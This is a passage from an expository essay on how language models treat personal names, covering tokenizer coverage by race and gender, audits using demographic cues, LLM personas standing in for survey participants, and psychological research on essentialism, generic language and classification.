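Nayeem and Rafiei then took 7,469 fairly common names strongly associated with one race and one gender, and compared the odds that at least one tokenizer had a token for the name. The odds ratios below are adjusted for each name's frequency and length.

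| Comparison | Odds ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Black-associated and white-associated names | 0.42 | 0.36–0.50 |
| Hispanic-associated and white-associated names | 0.47 | 0.41–0.55 |
| Asian- or Pacific Islander-associated and white-associated names | 1.55 | 1.26–1.91 |
| Male-associated and female-associated names | 3.36 | 2.98–3.78 |

Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. If half of the white-associated names of a certain frequency and length have a token (odds of 1), then about 30% of comparable Black-associated names have one (odds of 0.42). Before any adjustment, 64.8% of names associated with white men had a token, compared with 12.1% of names associated with Black women.

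The adjustment for frequency is imperfect because it counts people, while developers build tokenizers from text, and a name can be common in Florida but rare in print. A name can also have a token for unrelated reasons. "My" is a Vietnamese woman's name, but a tokenizer would have a token for it anyway because it is an English word. Short names that are also words may partly explain why Asian-associated names do so well, and having a token wouldn't mean that a model had learned much about them as names.

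#### The matched pairs

Nayeem and Rafiei built 200 pairs of names to test whether the number of tokens in a name makes a difference inside a model. One name in each pair was a single token in the Qwen, Llama and Ministral tokenizers, and the other needed two or three tokens. Both names had the same racial and gender association and were similar in frequency, length and the strength of that association. They built 25 pairs for each of eight groups, such as names associated with Hispanic women.

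The researchers used 200 pairs of prompts, and the two prompts in each pair differed only in the name. Each prompt described an applicant for a fellowship, a software internship or a business loan, or a patient with certain symptoms, and ended with "In one adjective, [name] seems". The researchers used 100 pairs to settle the details of the measurement and tested it on the other 100.

A language model processes text through a series of layers. NameTrace takes the model's state at a layer partway through and converts it into probabilities for a list of adjectives. The score for name $s$ is

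$$S(s) = \sum_a P(a \mid s)\,w_a$$

where $P(a \mid s)$ is the probability of adjective $a$ and $w_a$ is its weight, between −5 and 5. For the fellowship, "excellent" has a weight of 5, "promising" 0.94 and "lacking" −3.13. For patients, a higher score means greater concern, so "worried" has a positive weight and "healthy" a negative one.

On average, single-token names had higher scores in all four settings. The gaps were 0.131 for fellowships, 0.072 for hiring, 0.059 for patients and 0.051 for loans. These gaps are small, since moving 1.6 percentage points of probability from "lacking" to "excellent" would produce a gap of about 0.13. The average gap was positive in all eight groups, so differences between races or genders don't explain it. It varied by model, from large in Qwen to slight in Llama, and Ministral had a negative gap for loans.

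By the final layer, the gap had shrunk for fellowships and reversed for hiring and patients, so these results don't show that people with single-token names get better treatment. When the researchers pushed the models' internal states for the two names in opposite directions, the models' later choices between the candidates shifted as expected. This shows that the measured quantity can affect a decision, but not that the gap produced by the names themselves does.

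#### Why tokenization may not be the cause

Nayeem and Rafiei say that their design does not isolate tokenization as the cause, because nobody outside the companies knows how often each name appeared in a model's training text. Suppose two names are equally common among Florida residents, but novelists and journalists use one of them far more. That name is more likely to get its own token, and the model is also trained on more examples of it. The extra examples could explain the gap even if the token made no difference. A cleaner but expensive test would be to train two models on identical text with tokenizers that divide the names differently.

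The result complicates audits, whatever its cause. If a model responds differently to Emily and Lakisha, the difference may partly reflect how common each name is in the model's training data, not only the race it suggests. Pawar and colleagues chose popular names partly for this reason. The distinction matters less to a woman who gets a worse answer because her name is rare in print, and Black and Hispanic women are more likely to be in that position.

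### Names compared with other signs of identity

A name is only one of the ways a chatbot might pick up a user's race or gender. *Different Demographic Cues Yield Inconsistent Conclusions About LLM Personalization and Bias* (Tonneau, Sehgal and colleagues, January 2026) compares four: a stored name, a stored label such as "User is a Black male", an earlier conversation with a person from the group, and, for race only, a question in African American English. The researchers sent 14.8 million prompts to Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 2 7B and GPT-5.2. Users in the prompts asked whether to see a doctor, what salary to request or whether someone had broken the law, and the right answer never depended on race or gender.

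The four cues changed the answers in only partly similar ways, so they did not all convey the same thing. For a given racial group, the effects of names and explicit labels had a correlation of about 0.84, while dialect had a correlation of about 0.49 with the other cues. The effects of name lists from different sources agreed almost perfectly. The type of cue mattered more than the group it was meant to signal. The effects of Black and white versions of the same cue had a correlation of 0.98, while those of different cues for the same group had an average correlation of only 0.66.

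The direction of bias also depended on the cue. In eight of the nine combinations of three tasks and three models, at least two cues gave opposite and statistically distinct results for which race did better. The count for gender was also eight of nine. An auditor who used only one cue would have disagreed with the majority of cues 32.4% of the time for race and 22.6% for gender. Because the majority isn't necessarily right, these figures measure disagreement, not error.

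In *One Persona, Many Cues, Different Results*, Weeber, Neplenbroek and colleagues compared six cues across seven models. They also found that the cues were highly correlated overall, but that the choice of cue could still change a finding about bias.

Names rarely gave a different result from the majority, but they also produced almost no gap between Black and white users, possibly because the models often didn't connect the names with a race. Tonneau and colleagues asked the models to infer the user's race from the same prompts. GPT-5.2 answered "Black" for 99.3% of users with an explicit label, but for only 8.6% to 35.6% of those with a typically Black name, depending on the list. For Llama, the range was 4.7% to 11.2%. When Llama inferred that a user was Black, it was about 5 percentage points more likely to recommend medical care than when it inferred that the user was white. The race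 that the researchers meant to signal made no significant difference.

A model can also respond to a cue without inferring a race. OLMo never identified the dialect speakers as Black, yet dialect changed its answers more than it changed any other model's. Something else about the wording, such as its grammar or formality, must have affected its answers.

A finding that a model treats Tyrone and Todd alike is evidence about users with those names, but only weak evidence about Black and white users in general, who also differ in how they write and what they ask about. It is therefore a mistake to treat the result as a measurement of how the model responds to race. Names are still worth testing for their own sake, because chatbots do store them.

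One person may also have several names. In *Name of Thrones*, Sakunkoo and Sakunkoo (2025) asked language models to rank students by name and found that Western first names raised the perceived status of East and Southeast Asian students, especially girls. A student who uses both a Chinese and a Western name could therefore get a different evaluation depending on which one is on her essay.

### Bias inside the model and bias in its answers

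A model can represent names differently even when its outputs for them are equal. In *Who Do Language Models Think Is Competent?* (August 2026), Fuentes and Mueller measured how strongly three small Gemma and Llama models represented a user as an expert. Their scale was the models' internal states for sentences such as "I've studied this topic in depth for years" minus those for beginners' sentences. In a hiring test where only the name on a résumé signalled race and gender, the internal scores differed significantly between groups, but hiring rates did not.

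The evidence on race and gender is weaker than this suggests. In a separate test with professional questions, the paper's text reports that the internal scores differed by race and gender, but according to a caption, differences between these groups were not significant. The caption may refer only to the models' answers. The differences didn't always match stereotypes, since one Gemma model gave higher expertise scores to Black, Hispanic and low-income users. In Llama, rejected job candidates often had higher scores than accepted ones, so the scores may not measure expertise in that model.

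Nobody sees these internal differences, so they are not representational harms. But a difference that doesn't affect a model's answers today might affect them after developers retrain the model or users find new ways to prompt it, which is a reason to test it again when either happens.

### When adapting to a name helps

A user who tells a chatbot her name presumably wants it to address her correctly or sign her letters, but not necessarily to guess her religion or diet. Pawar and colleagues accept that a man called Takashi may welcome a suggestion of sushi, but warn that suggesting things based on a name can also reduce people to a stereotype. They add that people from immigrant or mixed families may experience repeated wrong guesses as small insults.

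Models favour American, Turkish, Chinese and Italian suggestions by default, so ignoring the user's name wouldn't make the answers neutral. This is the best argument for adapting answers to the name. If some culture is going to shape the answer, the user's own seems preferable to someone else's. But the argument only works if the model guesses the culture correctly, which is difficult with names like Maria and Jun. A varied list of suggestions avoids both the default and the guess, but is less specific.

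Whether a guess is reasonable also depends on the question. If Miaoran Li asks how to write his name in Chinese characters, the chatbot has to consider where the name comes from, and should ask which characters he uses. If he asks what to have for breakfast, his name is poor evidence of what he would like, though a wrong guess wastes only a moment. If he asks for medical or legal advice, a wrong guess could do serious harm, and he might never notice it.

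Asking Li what he wants would be more respectful than inferring it, but the chatbot still has to choose a question. Asking "Are you Chinese?" is itself a presumption, particularly if the chatbot never asks users called James anything similar. A menu of nationalities would bring back the problems of the checkbox. Frequent questions would also be tiresome, and some people have good reasons not to tell a company their religion or gender.

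When users state their identity, a chatbot no longer has to guess it from their names, but it can still stereotype them. Eloundou and colleagues tested profiles that said "I'm a woman" instead of giving a name. Harmful stereotypes were less common than with names, but they appeared in the same tasks. Tonneau and colleagues found that explicit labels produced gaps between Black and white users more often than names did.

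A chatbot would usually do better to ask for the information a task requires. "Do you have any particular dishes or ingredients in mind?" is more useful for planning a dinner than a question about ethnicity, and it works for a Korean who dislikes kimchi. Users should also be able to see and delete what the chatbot has stored about them.

Pawar and colleagues recommend telling users what a model has presumed about them. A note such as "I've suggested Japanese dishes because of your name" would let Takashi object, though it might irritate him more than the suggestions themselves. The note might also be inaccurate. For about 23% of the shared names in their study, the country a model gave when asked directly was unrelated to the cultures in its suggestions, so a model's stated guess does not reliably show what affected its answer.

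## Essentialist categories and how language strengthens them

According to the five-step argument, flattening (for example, suggesting kimchi to every user with a Korean name) leads people to see social categories as natural and fixed. Psychologists have studied this way of thinking for decades, often by telling children about invented groups, and their experiments only partly support the argument.

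### What psychological essentialism is

Psychological essentialism, which the psychologists Douglas Medin and Andrew Ortony set out in 1989, is a theory about how people think, so it could be true even if nothing had an essence. *Water Is and Is Not H2O, Depending on Who You Ask* summarises it as the theory that people tend to believe things have stable, essential properties that make them what they are. In one experiment, Gelman and Wellman told preschool children about a kangaroo adopted by goats and asked whether it would be good at hopping or climbing. The children consistently chose hopping. They evidently thought that something about the kangaroo would make it hop, however it was raised.

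People can reason about social groups in the same way. *Gender essentialism in transgender and cisgender children* defines gender essentialism as the belief that everyone is either a girl or a boy, and that gender is inborn, unchangeable and informative about a person's other characteristics.

Many psychologists, including Gelman and Nick Haslam, treat essentialism as a cluster of related beliefs. The table lists five of these beliefs and ways to test each one using invented groups called Zarpies and Vawns. The item about permanence comes from Noyes and Keil (2019), in *Generics designate kinds but not always essences*, and the others from Stephenson, Moran and colleagues (2025), in *Speaker knowledge modulates the effects of generic language on essentialist beliefs*.

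| Part | Belief | How researchers test it |
|---|---|---|
| Naturalness | Nature, not society, produces the group and its traits | Will a Zarpie's child have striped hair if a mother who is not a Zarpie brings it up? |
| Sharp boundaries | Members do not behave like outsiders | Does a Zarpie who sleeps in a tall tree sometimes sleep in a bed? |
| Immutability | Nobody can leave the group | Is it true that a Vawn can never become a non-Vawn? |
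| Uniformity | Members are alike | If one Zarpie buzzes when angry, how many others do? |
| Explanatory power | Membership explains what people do | Does this Zarpie avoid mud because many Zarpies fear it, or to keep his shoes clean? |

A person may hold some of these beliefs without the others, for instance thinking that all bankers are alike but not that anyone is born a banker. *When the Minority Thinks “Essentially” Like the Majority* separates the belief that a group is a natural kind, like gold, from the belief that it is a unified whole (entitativity). Roughly, naturalness, sharp boundaries and immutability belong with the first belief, and uniformity and explanatory power with the second. Much of the disagreement about the experiments depends on which of these beliefs the researchers measured.

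### Stereotypes, reification and ordinary sorting

Critics of language software often mention essentialism together with stereotyping, reification and classification. Each of the following examples fits only one of the four terms:

- *Essentialism*: The children believed that the kangaroo had a nature that the goats could not change. Kangaroos are not a social group, and people did not invent the category.
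- *Stereotyping*: "Librarians are quiet" exaggerates how alike librarians are, but nobody thinks they were born librarians.
- *Reification*: A historian sorts the people in a medieval tax roll into the racial categories of the 1977 US directive. She treats categories that officials drew up as if they had always existed, though she has no view about anyone's traits or inner nature.
- *Mere classification*: A school seats exam candidates by the first letter of their surname, and nobody supposes that the pupils from A to F have anything else in common.

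These often occur together. A man who says that women are bad at maths because of their brains both stereotypes and essentialises them. The people who design or use a gender classifier with two labels can essentialise others in the psychological sense, but the classifier itself cannot, because it has no beliefs.

Corvi and colleagues make essentialism part of their definition of stereotyping. They say a statement stereotypes a group if it presents the members as alike and different from outsiders, and treats the characteristic they supposedly share as a sign of authentic membership. Their example is "Gay men are not very masculine", which presents gay men as alike, contrasts them with straight men, and implies that a masculine gay man is less authentically gay. "Obviously bisexuals are messed up" demeans bisexual people rather than stereotyping them, because it doesn't treat being messed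 up as a sign of being authentically bisexual.

The definition uses "essentialise" in a weaker sense than psychologists do. It covers uniformity within a group and a contrast with outsiders, but a statement can meet it without implying that anyone was born with the characteristic or will always have it. "Librarians are quiet" might count as essentialising librarians. Annotators who apply the definition to a chatbot's output can measure how often the chatbot makes groups sound uniform, but not how often it makes their traits sound inborn.

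*Taxonomizing and Measuring Representational Harms* (Katzman, Wang and colleagues, 2023), a paper on image-tagging software, lists "reifying social groups" as one of four types of representational harm, alongside stereotyping, demeaning and erasing them. People contest and change the boundaries of social groups, but a tagging program applies a list of tags that its developers fixed in advance. If its only tags for gender are "man" and "woman", the program relies on the beliefs that there are two genders and that anyone can tell a person's gender by looking.

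Katzman and colleagues suggest several signs of reification, such as the mere presence of tags for different races. A less obvious sign is a program that appears to apply gender tags perfectly. They say that perfect accuracy is impossible because appearance does not determine gender, so a perfect score probably means that whoever labelled the test images made the same assumptions as the developers.

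The simplest remedy is to remove the tags, but this can erase the groups they name. Katzman and colleagues think the right choice depends on the use. A social media company might drop tags that could demean people, while developers of software that describes pictures to blind users might decide that leaving a group out is worse than sometimes applying its tag wrongly.

All of these signs come from looking at software, but researchers have to study people to find out whether a label or a sentence makes anyone's beliefs more essentialist.

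### What people learn about Zarpies

Most of the relevant experiments concern *generics*, which are statements about a category as a whole, such as "Girls like pink". "This girl likes pink" is a specific statement, and "Most girls like pink" is a quantified one. In *How generic language shapes the development of social thought*, Rhodes, Gelman and Leslie propose that children take a generic as a sign that the category is natural and objective. If they are right, even a compliment such as "Girls are great at math" could encourage essentialism.

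The best-known evidence comes from experiments that Rhodes, Leslie and Tworek published in 2012. *Giving Generic Language Another Thought* (Neufeld, Bosse and colleagues) describes how adults and three- and four-year-old children read a picture book about Zarpies. One version used generics ("Zarpies sleep in tall trees"), another used specific statements with the group's name ("This Zarpie sleeps in tall trees"), and a third left the name out ("This one sleeps in tall trees"). The researchers then asked questions such as whether an adopted Zarpie would take after its Zarpie mother or its adoptive mother. Both children and adults gave more essentialist answers after reading the generic version.

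In a further study of how such beliefs might spread, Rhodes and her co-authors led some parents to hold essentialist views of Zarpies. These parents then used more than twice as many generics as the other parents when talking to their children about Zarpies. Parents could therefore pass on an essentialist belief without stating it.

*Generic References To Gender Predict Essentialism And Stereotyping* (2026) reports a similar pattern for a real category. The researchers recorded 192 pairs of parents and children aged three to five talking about gender. Parents' generics predicted children's essentialist beliefs even when the generics contradicted a stereotype. But parents who use many generics may differ from other parents in other ways that affect those beliefs, so the recordings can't show that the generics were the cause.

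### Does a generic imply an essence?

The philosopher Jennifer Saul pointed out that experiments like the picture-book one compare generics only with statements about individuals. Perhaps any statement that suggests a trait is common would have the same effect. Saul also argued that a remark about one person can essentialise. If someone mentions that a friend's abusive husband is Asian, the listener may infer that this is relevant, since otherwise there would be no reason to mention it.

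Hoicka, Saul and colleagues followed this up in a 2021 study that compared generics with statements such as "Most Zarpies sleep in tall trees". Both kinds of statement led adults, and to some extent children, to expect a new Zarpie to sleep in a tall tree. But neither led them to think that a Zarpie child who grew up in a different environment would still do so, which means the participants had generalised about Zarpies without essentialising them.

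Noyes and Keil explain this with the idea of a *kind*, a category that supports predictions and explanations whether nature or society produced it. In their 2019 experiments with adults, generics strongly affected how much participants agreed, for example, that all Vawns are basically the same. The effect was small for claims that Vawns have internal properties that cause their behaviour, or that people didn't invent the category. Generics about biological properties made participants more essentialist, but those about cultural or neutral properties did not.

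In *There is no privileged link between kinds and essences early in development*, Noyes and Keil (2020) repeated the test with 240 American children aged four to nine. Each child heard 16 generics about a group called Vawnsies. For some children these were mostly about bodies ("Vawnsies have freckles on their feet"), and for others about customs and beliefs ("Vawnsies think stones can come alive"). Children in both conditions usually agreed that an individual had a property because they were a Vawnsie. They then heard about a Vawnsie baby raised by an American woman. Children who had heard biological generics said 65% of the time that the baby would have the Vawnsie properties, compared with 27% for those who had heard cultural generics.

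Children aged four and five did not distinguish between the two types of property, but they did not assume that both were inborn. They expected the baby to have the Vawnsie properties only 38% of the time. If essentialism were young children's default, one would expect a figure well above 50%.

Every child in the experiment heard generics, with no comparison group that heard only specific statements, so generics could still have raised the 27% from a lower figure. Noyes and Keil also warn that children in many cultures assume gender is natural, so results about an invented group may not apply to gender.

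Stephenson and colleagues found a larger effect of generics, but only from some speakers. In two experiments with a total of 448 children and 433 adults, a narrator claimed to have lived in the Zarpies' town for a long time or never to have been there. Generics from a narrator who seemed knowledgeable roughly doubled adults' odds of giving an essentialist answer in the first experiment and tripled them in the second, while generics from one who seemed ignorant made no reliable difference to adults.

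In the first experiment, where all the questions came at the end, children ignored how much the narrator knew. In the second, they answered after each statement, and generics tripled their odds of an essentialist answer too, but again only when the speaker was knowledgeable. The second experiment asked only about explanatory power, boundaries and uniformity, not whether Zarpies' traits are inborn, so Noyes and Keil could reply that participants had learned that Zarpies are a kind.

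*How and when do generic language and structural explanations shape essentialist beliefs* (Shapira, Wolcott and colleagues, 2025) gives more support to Rhodes. It compared generic, quantified and specific statements on ten dimensions of essentialism. Generics led people to see the groups as both natural and informative kinds. This is hard to reconcile with the 2021 study, in which generics and quantified statements had much the same effect.

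The dispute is partly about terminology. Neufeld and colleagues point out that some of what Noyes and Keil count as belief in a kind is close to what other researchers mean by belief in an essence. The safest conclusion is that generics make people see a group as more uniform and membership in it as more informative. Generics can also make the group's traits seem inborn, but this probably depends on what the generic is about, who says it and which group it describes.

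### From picture books to software

These experiments apply much better to some software than to others. When a gender classifier labels Miaoran "female", or a chatbot calls him "she", the output is about one person. That makes it closer to "This Zarpie sleeps in a tall tree", the wording that produced less essentialism in the picture-book study. People who see thousands of such labels might still come to believe that gender comes in two types and can be told from a name, but the research on generics doesn't test this.

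Chatbots also make general statements about groups, such as when a user asks what people eat in Korea. *Not What, But How* (2026) describes a way to find such statements in a model's answers. A second language model checks whether an answer names a group, whether it uses a grammatical form typical of generalisations, and whether it attributes lasting traits to the whole group. An auditor could use this method to count generalisations, though the count would not measure what readers infer from them.

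Statements about naming customs are probably among the less risky generics. "Icelanders use patronymics" describes something people learn, so, going by Noyes and Keil's results, most readers would attribute it to upbringing. They might still conclude that all Icelanders follow the custom, which would flatten Icelandic naming practices even if readers didn't attribute them to an inborn nature.

The speaker's knowledge could matter more when the speaker is a chatbot. If people treat a chatbot as well informed, its generics may influence them as much as the knowledgeable narrator's, though perhaps less if the chatbot hedges. Both are guesses, because no published experiment seems to have measured people's essentialist beliefs after they read a language model's text.

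The closest studies measure beliefs other than essentialism. In *Humanlike AI Can Strengthen Women’s Belief in Sexist Stereotypes*, brief conversations with a chatbot that asserted a stereotype about gender and maths strengthened some women's belief in it, partly because they saw the chatbot as having a mind and trusted it. Neither liberal women nor conservative men showed this effect. *Evaluating Human Sensitivity to Gender Biased AI-Generated Content* (2026) asked people how much they agreed with statements, some from Google's autocomplete. Telling participants that a statement might come from AI did not significantly change their responses.

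*From Perceived Effectiveness to Measured Impact* (2025) describes an experiment in which people saw either stereotypes or messages meant to counter them. The researchers then measured bias indirectly by asking participants how many of five statements they agreed with, but not which ones. The group that had seen stereotypes showed the least bias. This may be a chance result or a reaction against offensive statements, but it suggests that people do not simply absorb the stereotypes they read.

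The missing experiment would be fairly cheap to run, since Stephenson and colleagues used only about 220 adults in each of their experiments. Researchers could randomly assign adults to read a chatbot's description of an unfamiliar group in generic or specific statements, and then ask them about all five parts of essentialism. Telling half of them that a person wrote the text would show whether the supposed source affects their answers.

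Language models would be poor substitutes for the participants, although using them would be cheaper still. Pohl, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *LLMs struggle to simulate human belief updates in controlled environments*, asked 391 people in the UK for their views on three topics before and after they read Reddit comments. Six models then tried to imitate each person from a profile of their demographic and personality traits. All six failed to reproduce people's initial views, and none could faithfully simulate how people changed their minds when it started from the views it had generated itself.

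### When a model speaks for a group

Using language models in place of people can also misrepresent whole groups. Wang, Morgenstern and Dickerson (2024), in *Large language models that replace human participants*, compared answers from 3,200 people in the United States with answers from four models instructed to speak as members of particular groups. The study covered 16 identities, defined by race, gender, a combination of the two, age or disability.

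Some questions asked what it is like to have a certain identity, some asked for political opinions, and others asked participants to judge whether a message was toxic or to rephrase it more positively. Three more, on topics such as an app for renting personalities, tested the range of a model's ideas. For each identity, the researchers collected 100 answers from every source, compared their wording and meaning, and placed them on five-point scales.

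#### Outsiders' views of a group

Wang and colleagues expected models speaking as members of a group to sound like outsiders, because people writing online seldom state their race or gender. When the words "a blind person" appear in the training data, the author may well be sighted, so a model that has to speak as a blind person could reproduce what sighted people imagine blindness is like. When GPT-4 had to discuss immigration as someone with impaired vision, it mentioned being unable to see the crowds at the border.

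To test this more widely, the researchers asked some people to answer as members of a group they didn't belong to, and checked whether each model's answers were closer to these imitations or to the answers of real members. With six measures of similarity and four models, they made 24 comparisons for each identity on the question about what life is like. The models' answers were significantly closer to the imitations in 23 of these comparisons for white people, 18 for people with impaired vision and 16 for non-binary people. On the political questions, the same was true of more than half the comparisons for women and Generation Z, but not for white people. The researchers found no such effect on the tasks about toxicity and positive wording.

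The result for white people shows that the problem also affects groups that are not marginalised. Wang and colleagues suggest that white people rarely mention their own race because they regard it as the norm, so other people write much of the text that mentions it. They argue that misportrayal does more damage to groups that outsiders have long spoken for. For example, autistic people's requests for less stigma have been passed over in favour of the medical treatment that relatives may prefer.

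#### Less variety than real people

The models' answers also varied less than people's, for every question and on nearly every measure of diversity. On the five-point scales, GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 tended to use only three of the five options across 100 answers. Models speaking as non-binary people repeatedly complained that others ignored their pronouns. Real non-binary participants gave more complicated accounts, including one from a person who uses both "he" and "they".

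Wang and colleagues attribute the flattening to cross-entropy, the quantity that developers minimise when they train a model to predict text. They argue that it rewards likely outputs and so discourages variety. This explanation is doubtful. Suppose a proportion $p$ of writers answer a question with "yes" and the rest with "no", and the model gives "yes" a probability of $q$. The average loss is

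$$L(q) = -p\log q - (1-p)\log(1-q)$$

which is lowest when $q = p$. If 60% of writers say "yes", a model that gives "yes" a probability of 60% has a loss of about 0.67, while one that gives it 90% has a loss of about 0.98. Cross-entropy therefore penalises a model for making people sound more alike than they are.

The flatness in the data is real, but later training that rewards preferred answers is a more likely cause. Wang and colleagues suggest this themselves for the two GPT models, which were especially flat. The cause matters because they predict that newer models will have the same limitations as long as developers use this kind of loss. They ran their tests in July and August 2023, so they could not check this prediction on newer models.

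Some later models seem to have similar problems. According to Penn State, researchers asked more than 1,500 personas from models including GPT-4o and DeepSeek v2.5 about their lives, and concluded that the chatbots represented people from some backgrounds poorly. Those models are also well behind the ones people use at the end of 2026.

#### The assumption in the prompt

A third problem would remain even if the answers were accurate and varied. Wang and colleagues argue that telling a model to speak as a Black woman essentialises identity, because it assumes that being a Black woman makes a relevant difference to what someone says. Of the five parts, such a prompt assumes explanatory power and some uniformity, but it need not assume that the difference is inborn.

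Some outputs were caricatures. In reply to a friend's social media post about moving to a new planet, GPT-4 wrote "Hey sis" as a Black woman and "Hey buddy" as a white man. *The Prompt Makes the Person(a)* (2025) looks for subtler caricatures by finding words that models use significantly more often when they describe themselves as, for example, Black rather than white. It warns that self-descriptions that differ only by race or gender risk essentialising those characteristics.

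Neither study shows that reading such text makes people more essentialist. Wang and colleagues' participants supplied answers for comparison, so the results concern only how models portray groups.

#### Names, temperature and cats

Wang and colleagues advise against replacing human participants with language models when identity matters to the question, but they tested ways to reduce the harm when researchers use models to supplement participants, as in a pilot study. In one test, they replaced the label "Black man" with a name such as Darnell Pierre, because texts appear with their writers' names more often than with racial labels. This usually brought the answers closer to those of real Black men and women but didn't match them fully, and it helped less for white people. Names are also an unreliable cue to race, and a researcher who chooses "Darnell" to get a Black man's opinion still assumes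 that Black men have a characteristic one.

Raising the temperature setting, which makes a model's choice of words more random, did not fix the flattening. At the highest setting, GPT-4 used as wide a variety of words as people did, but only because it had begun to write nonsense. Its answers were still less diverse in meaning than people's.

The most useful alternative was for researchers who only want a wide range of ideas. Wang and colleagues gave the models random personas built from everyday details, such as owning a cat called George. These personas produced the widest range of answers on three of the four models, and astrological signs and personality types did well on the fourth. Researchers with this goal have little reason to use race if a star sign works as well.

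### Essentialist belief and prejudice

The five-step argument needs evidence that essentialist beliefs about a group make people less fair to its members, because such beliefs could be mistaken without having that effect.

Diesendruck and Menahem (2015), in *Essentialism promotes children's inter-ethnic bias*, read stories to 48 secular Jewish six-year-olds in Israel. Children who heard a story that emphasised essentialism about ethnicity then drew a Jewish and an Arab character farther apart than children who heard other stories, and gave the Jewish character a more positive expression. This is evidence of a causal effect, but the sample was small, the children drew immediately after hearing the story, and the story taught essentialism much more directly than a name field or a pronoun could.

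The effect may also depend on the type of essentialism. *When the Minority Thinks "Essentially" Like the Majority* reports that Black participants distinguished between biological causes of white people's bodily features and of their behaviour, and that only belief in biological causes of behaviour predicted prejudice. *The (Biological or Cultural) Essence of Essentialism* (Soylu Yalcinkaya, Estrada-Villalta and Adams, 2017) separates biological essentialism from the belief that a group has a cultural essence. It proposes that the cultural belief may affect support for policies such as affirmative action differently among Black and Latino Americans than among white Americans. A minority that insists on a shared culture to win recognition may be essentialist without looking down on anyone.

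### But categories often predict well

Social categories can be useful because they support accurate predictions, but that accuracy is not evidence that the people in a category share an inner nature. For example, a second name ending in "-dóttir" predicts that an Icelander is a woman, and someone who ignores this will make more mistakes. The prediction works because Icelanders follow a rule for naming daughters, and it would fail if they changed the rule.

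Suppose 80% of the children in group A speak French, but only 20% of those in group B. Guessing from the group alone is right 80% of the time. Now suppose the town has two schools. At the one that teaches French well, 90% of pupils speak it regardless of their group, and at the other only 10% do. Seven eighths of group A attend the good school, but only one eighth of group B:

$$\tfrac{7}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{1}{8}(0.1) = 0.8 \qquad \tfrac{1}{8}(0.9) + \tfrac{7}{8}(0.1) = 0.2$$

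Once we know which school a child attends, knowing the child's group doesn't help us predict which language the child speaks. "Children in group A usually speak French" is a true description of this town. The essentialist claim is that they speak French because of what they are, which implies that a child from group A would speak it even at the other school. As with the kangaroo and the goats, the question is whether the trait would persist in a different environment, and here it would not.

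*Splits! Flexible Sociocultural Linguistic Investigation at Scale* (2025) applies a similar idea to data. It groups texts by their writers' demographics and by 89 topics, so researchers can compare how groups write about the same thing. A difference between two groups may disappear when both are discussing football. If it doesn't, something other than the topic must explain it, possibly schooling, income or another factor that nobody measured.

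People can also accept a generic on weak evidence. Neufeld and colleagues describe a proposal that people accept "Ks are F" when relatively few Ks are F, especially if F is something dangerous, but infer from the same sentence that most Ks are F. Someone could then defend "sharks are dangerous" as true while listeners overestimate how many sharks attack people. Neufeld and colleagues think this pattern is less distinctive of generics than its proponents claim, but it is a good reason to state a proportion where one is available.

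### Measuring inequality needs categories too

Even if naming a group strengthens essentialism, it would be a mistake to stop recording groups in the example of the two schools. Comparing pupils within each school makes the gap in French disappear, but it also hides that most of group B attends the worse school. Only a record of each child's group can reveal this.

Counting school places by group requires a rule for deciding who belongs, such as the parents' own answer, and an assumption that membership affects how schools or officials treat people. It doesn't require any claim about the members' nature. Researchers can say which aspect of membership they recorded, revise the categories later and let people choose more than one. Readers may still misread the figures, but these steps give them less reason to think the categories are natural.

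Giving a social explanation for a gap between groups does not always make readers less essentialist. Neufeld and colleagues give the example of "Girls play with dolls", which someone can explain by an inborn liking for dolls or by the fact that toy shops put dolls in the girls' section. Shapira and colleagues found that adding a social explanation made readers less essentialist about invented groups but slightly more essentialist about real ones, such as Mexican immigrants. An organisation that publishes figures on inequality should therefore test how readers interpret the accompanying text.

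## How naming and classification reinforce power structures

Essentialist beliefs don't by themselves disadvantage a group, since aristocrats benefited from such beliefs about them. The five-step argument therefore also depends on the claim that naming and classification help keep hierarchies in place. Gautam and colleagues call this the "reinforcement" of power structures, a word with several possible meanings.

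### Four meanings of "reinforce"

Suppose a city moves its housing applications to a website that requires a surname, and people with a single name wait longer for a flat than everyone else. A critic who says the website reinforces their low standing could mean any of the following.

| Meaning | Claim about the website | Evidence that would support it |
|---|---|---|
| Reflect | It passes on a gap that other things produce | The gap is the same with or without the website |
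| Cause | It creates the gap or widens it | The gap grows after the website arrives, but not in similar cities without one |
| Sustain | It keeps the gap from closing | The gap closes more slowly than in similar cities without one |
| Legitimise | It makes the gap look fair or normal | People who use the website judge the gap to be fairer than people who don't |

A website can sustain a gap that is getting smaller. Say that single-named applicants wait ten weeks longer than others in two cities. Five years later the extra wait is nine weeks in the city with the website, and six weeks in a city that kept its paper forms and clerks. The estimated effect of the website is

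$$(9 - 10) - (6 - 10) = 3 \text{ weeks}$$

Someone who looked only at the first city would see a one-week improvement and might credit the website with it. The calculation assumes that both cities would otherwise have followed the same path, which would be wrong if the second had also built a lot of housing.

Critics of name software rarely offer comparisons like this and rely more on general theories of classification. The lack of such comparisons is part of what Chien and Danks meant when they complained about missing causation.

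### Theories of classification and status

In *Sorting Things Out* (1999), Geoffrey Bowker and Susan Leigh Star examine official classifications of diseases, of nurses' work and of race under apartheid. They argue that every category favours one point of view and silences another. Nobody can avoid this, but people stop noticing it once the categories are part of forms, databases and routines. Bowker and Star call it "torque" when an official category and a person's life conflict. In 1966, for example, South African officials reclassified Sandra Laing, a schoolgirl whose parents were both legally white, as Coloured, and she had to leave her school.

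Racial classification under apartheid plainly caused harm, because South African law used it to decide where people could live, whom they could marry and which school they could attend. No such laws depend on the gender field of a conference form. Bowker and Star's work is therefore a good reason to find out what other institutions do with an entry on a form, but we can't conclude from it, before checking, that the entry matters.

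The philosopher Ian Hacking studied how classification changes the people classified. People, unlike quarks, can learn how experts describe them and act differently as a result, and the experts then have to revise the description. Hacking called this a looping effect. One example is multiple personality. In the early 1970s patients typically had two or three personalities, and within a decade, according to Hacking, the average was 17.

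Gautam and colleagues report that non-gendered names are becoming more popular in the United States and Israel, and cite research in which half of the gender-nonconforming people who changed their names chose a neutral one. A gender classifier trained on old birth records will make more mistakes as these names spread. Nobody has shown that parents choose them in reaction to software, though some may be reacting to the same expectations about gender that are built into the software.

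Looping can also weaken a hierarchy. Hacking pointed out that gay people took over a label that doctors had applied to them and gave it a meaning of their own. His theory predicts that people will respond to a category, but not that they will lose status as a result.

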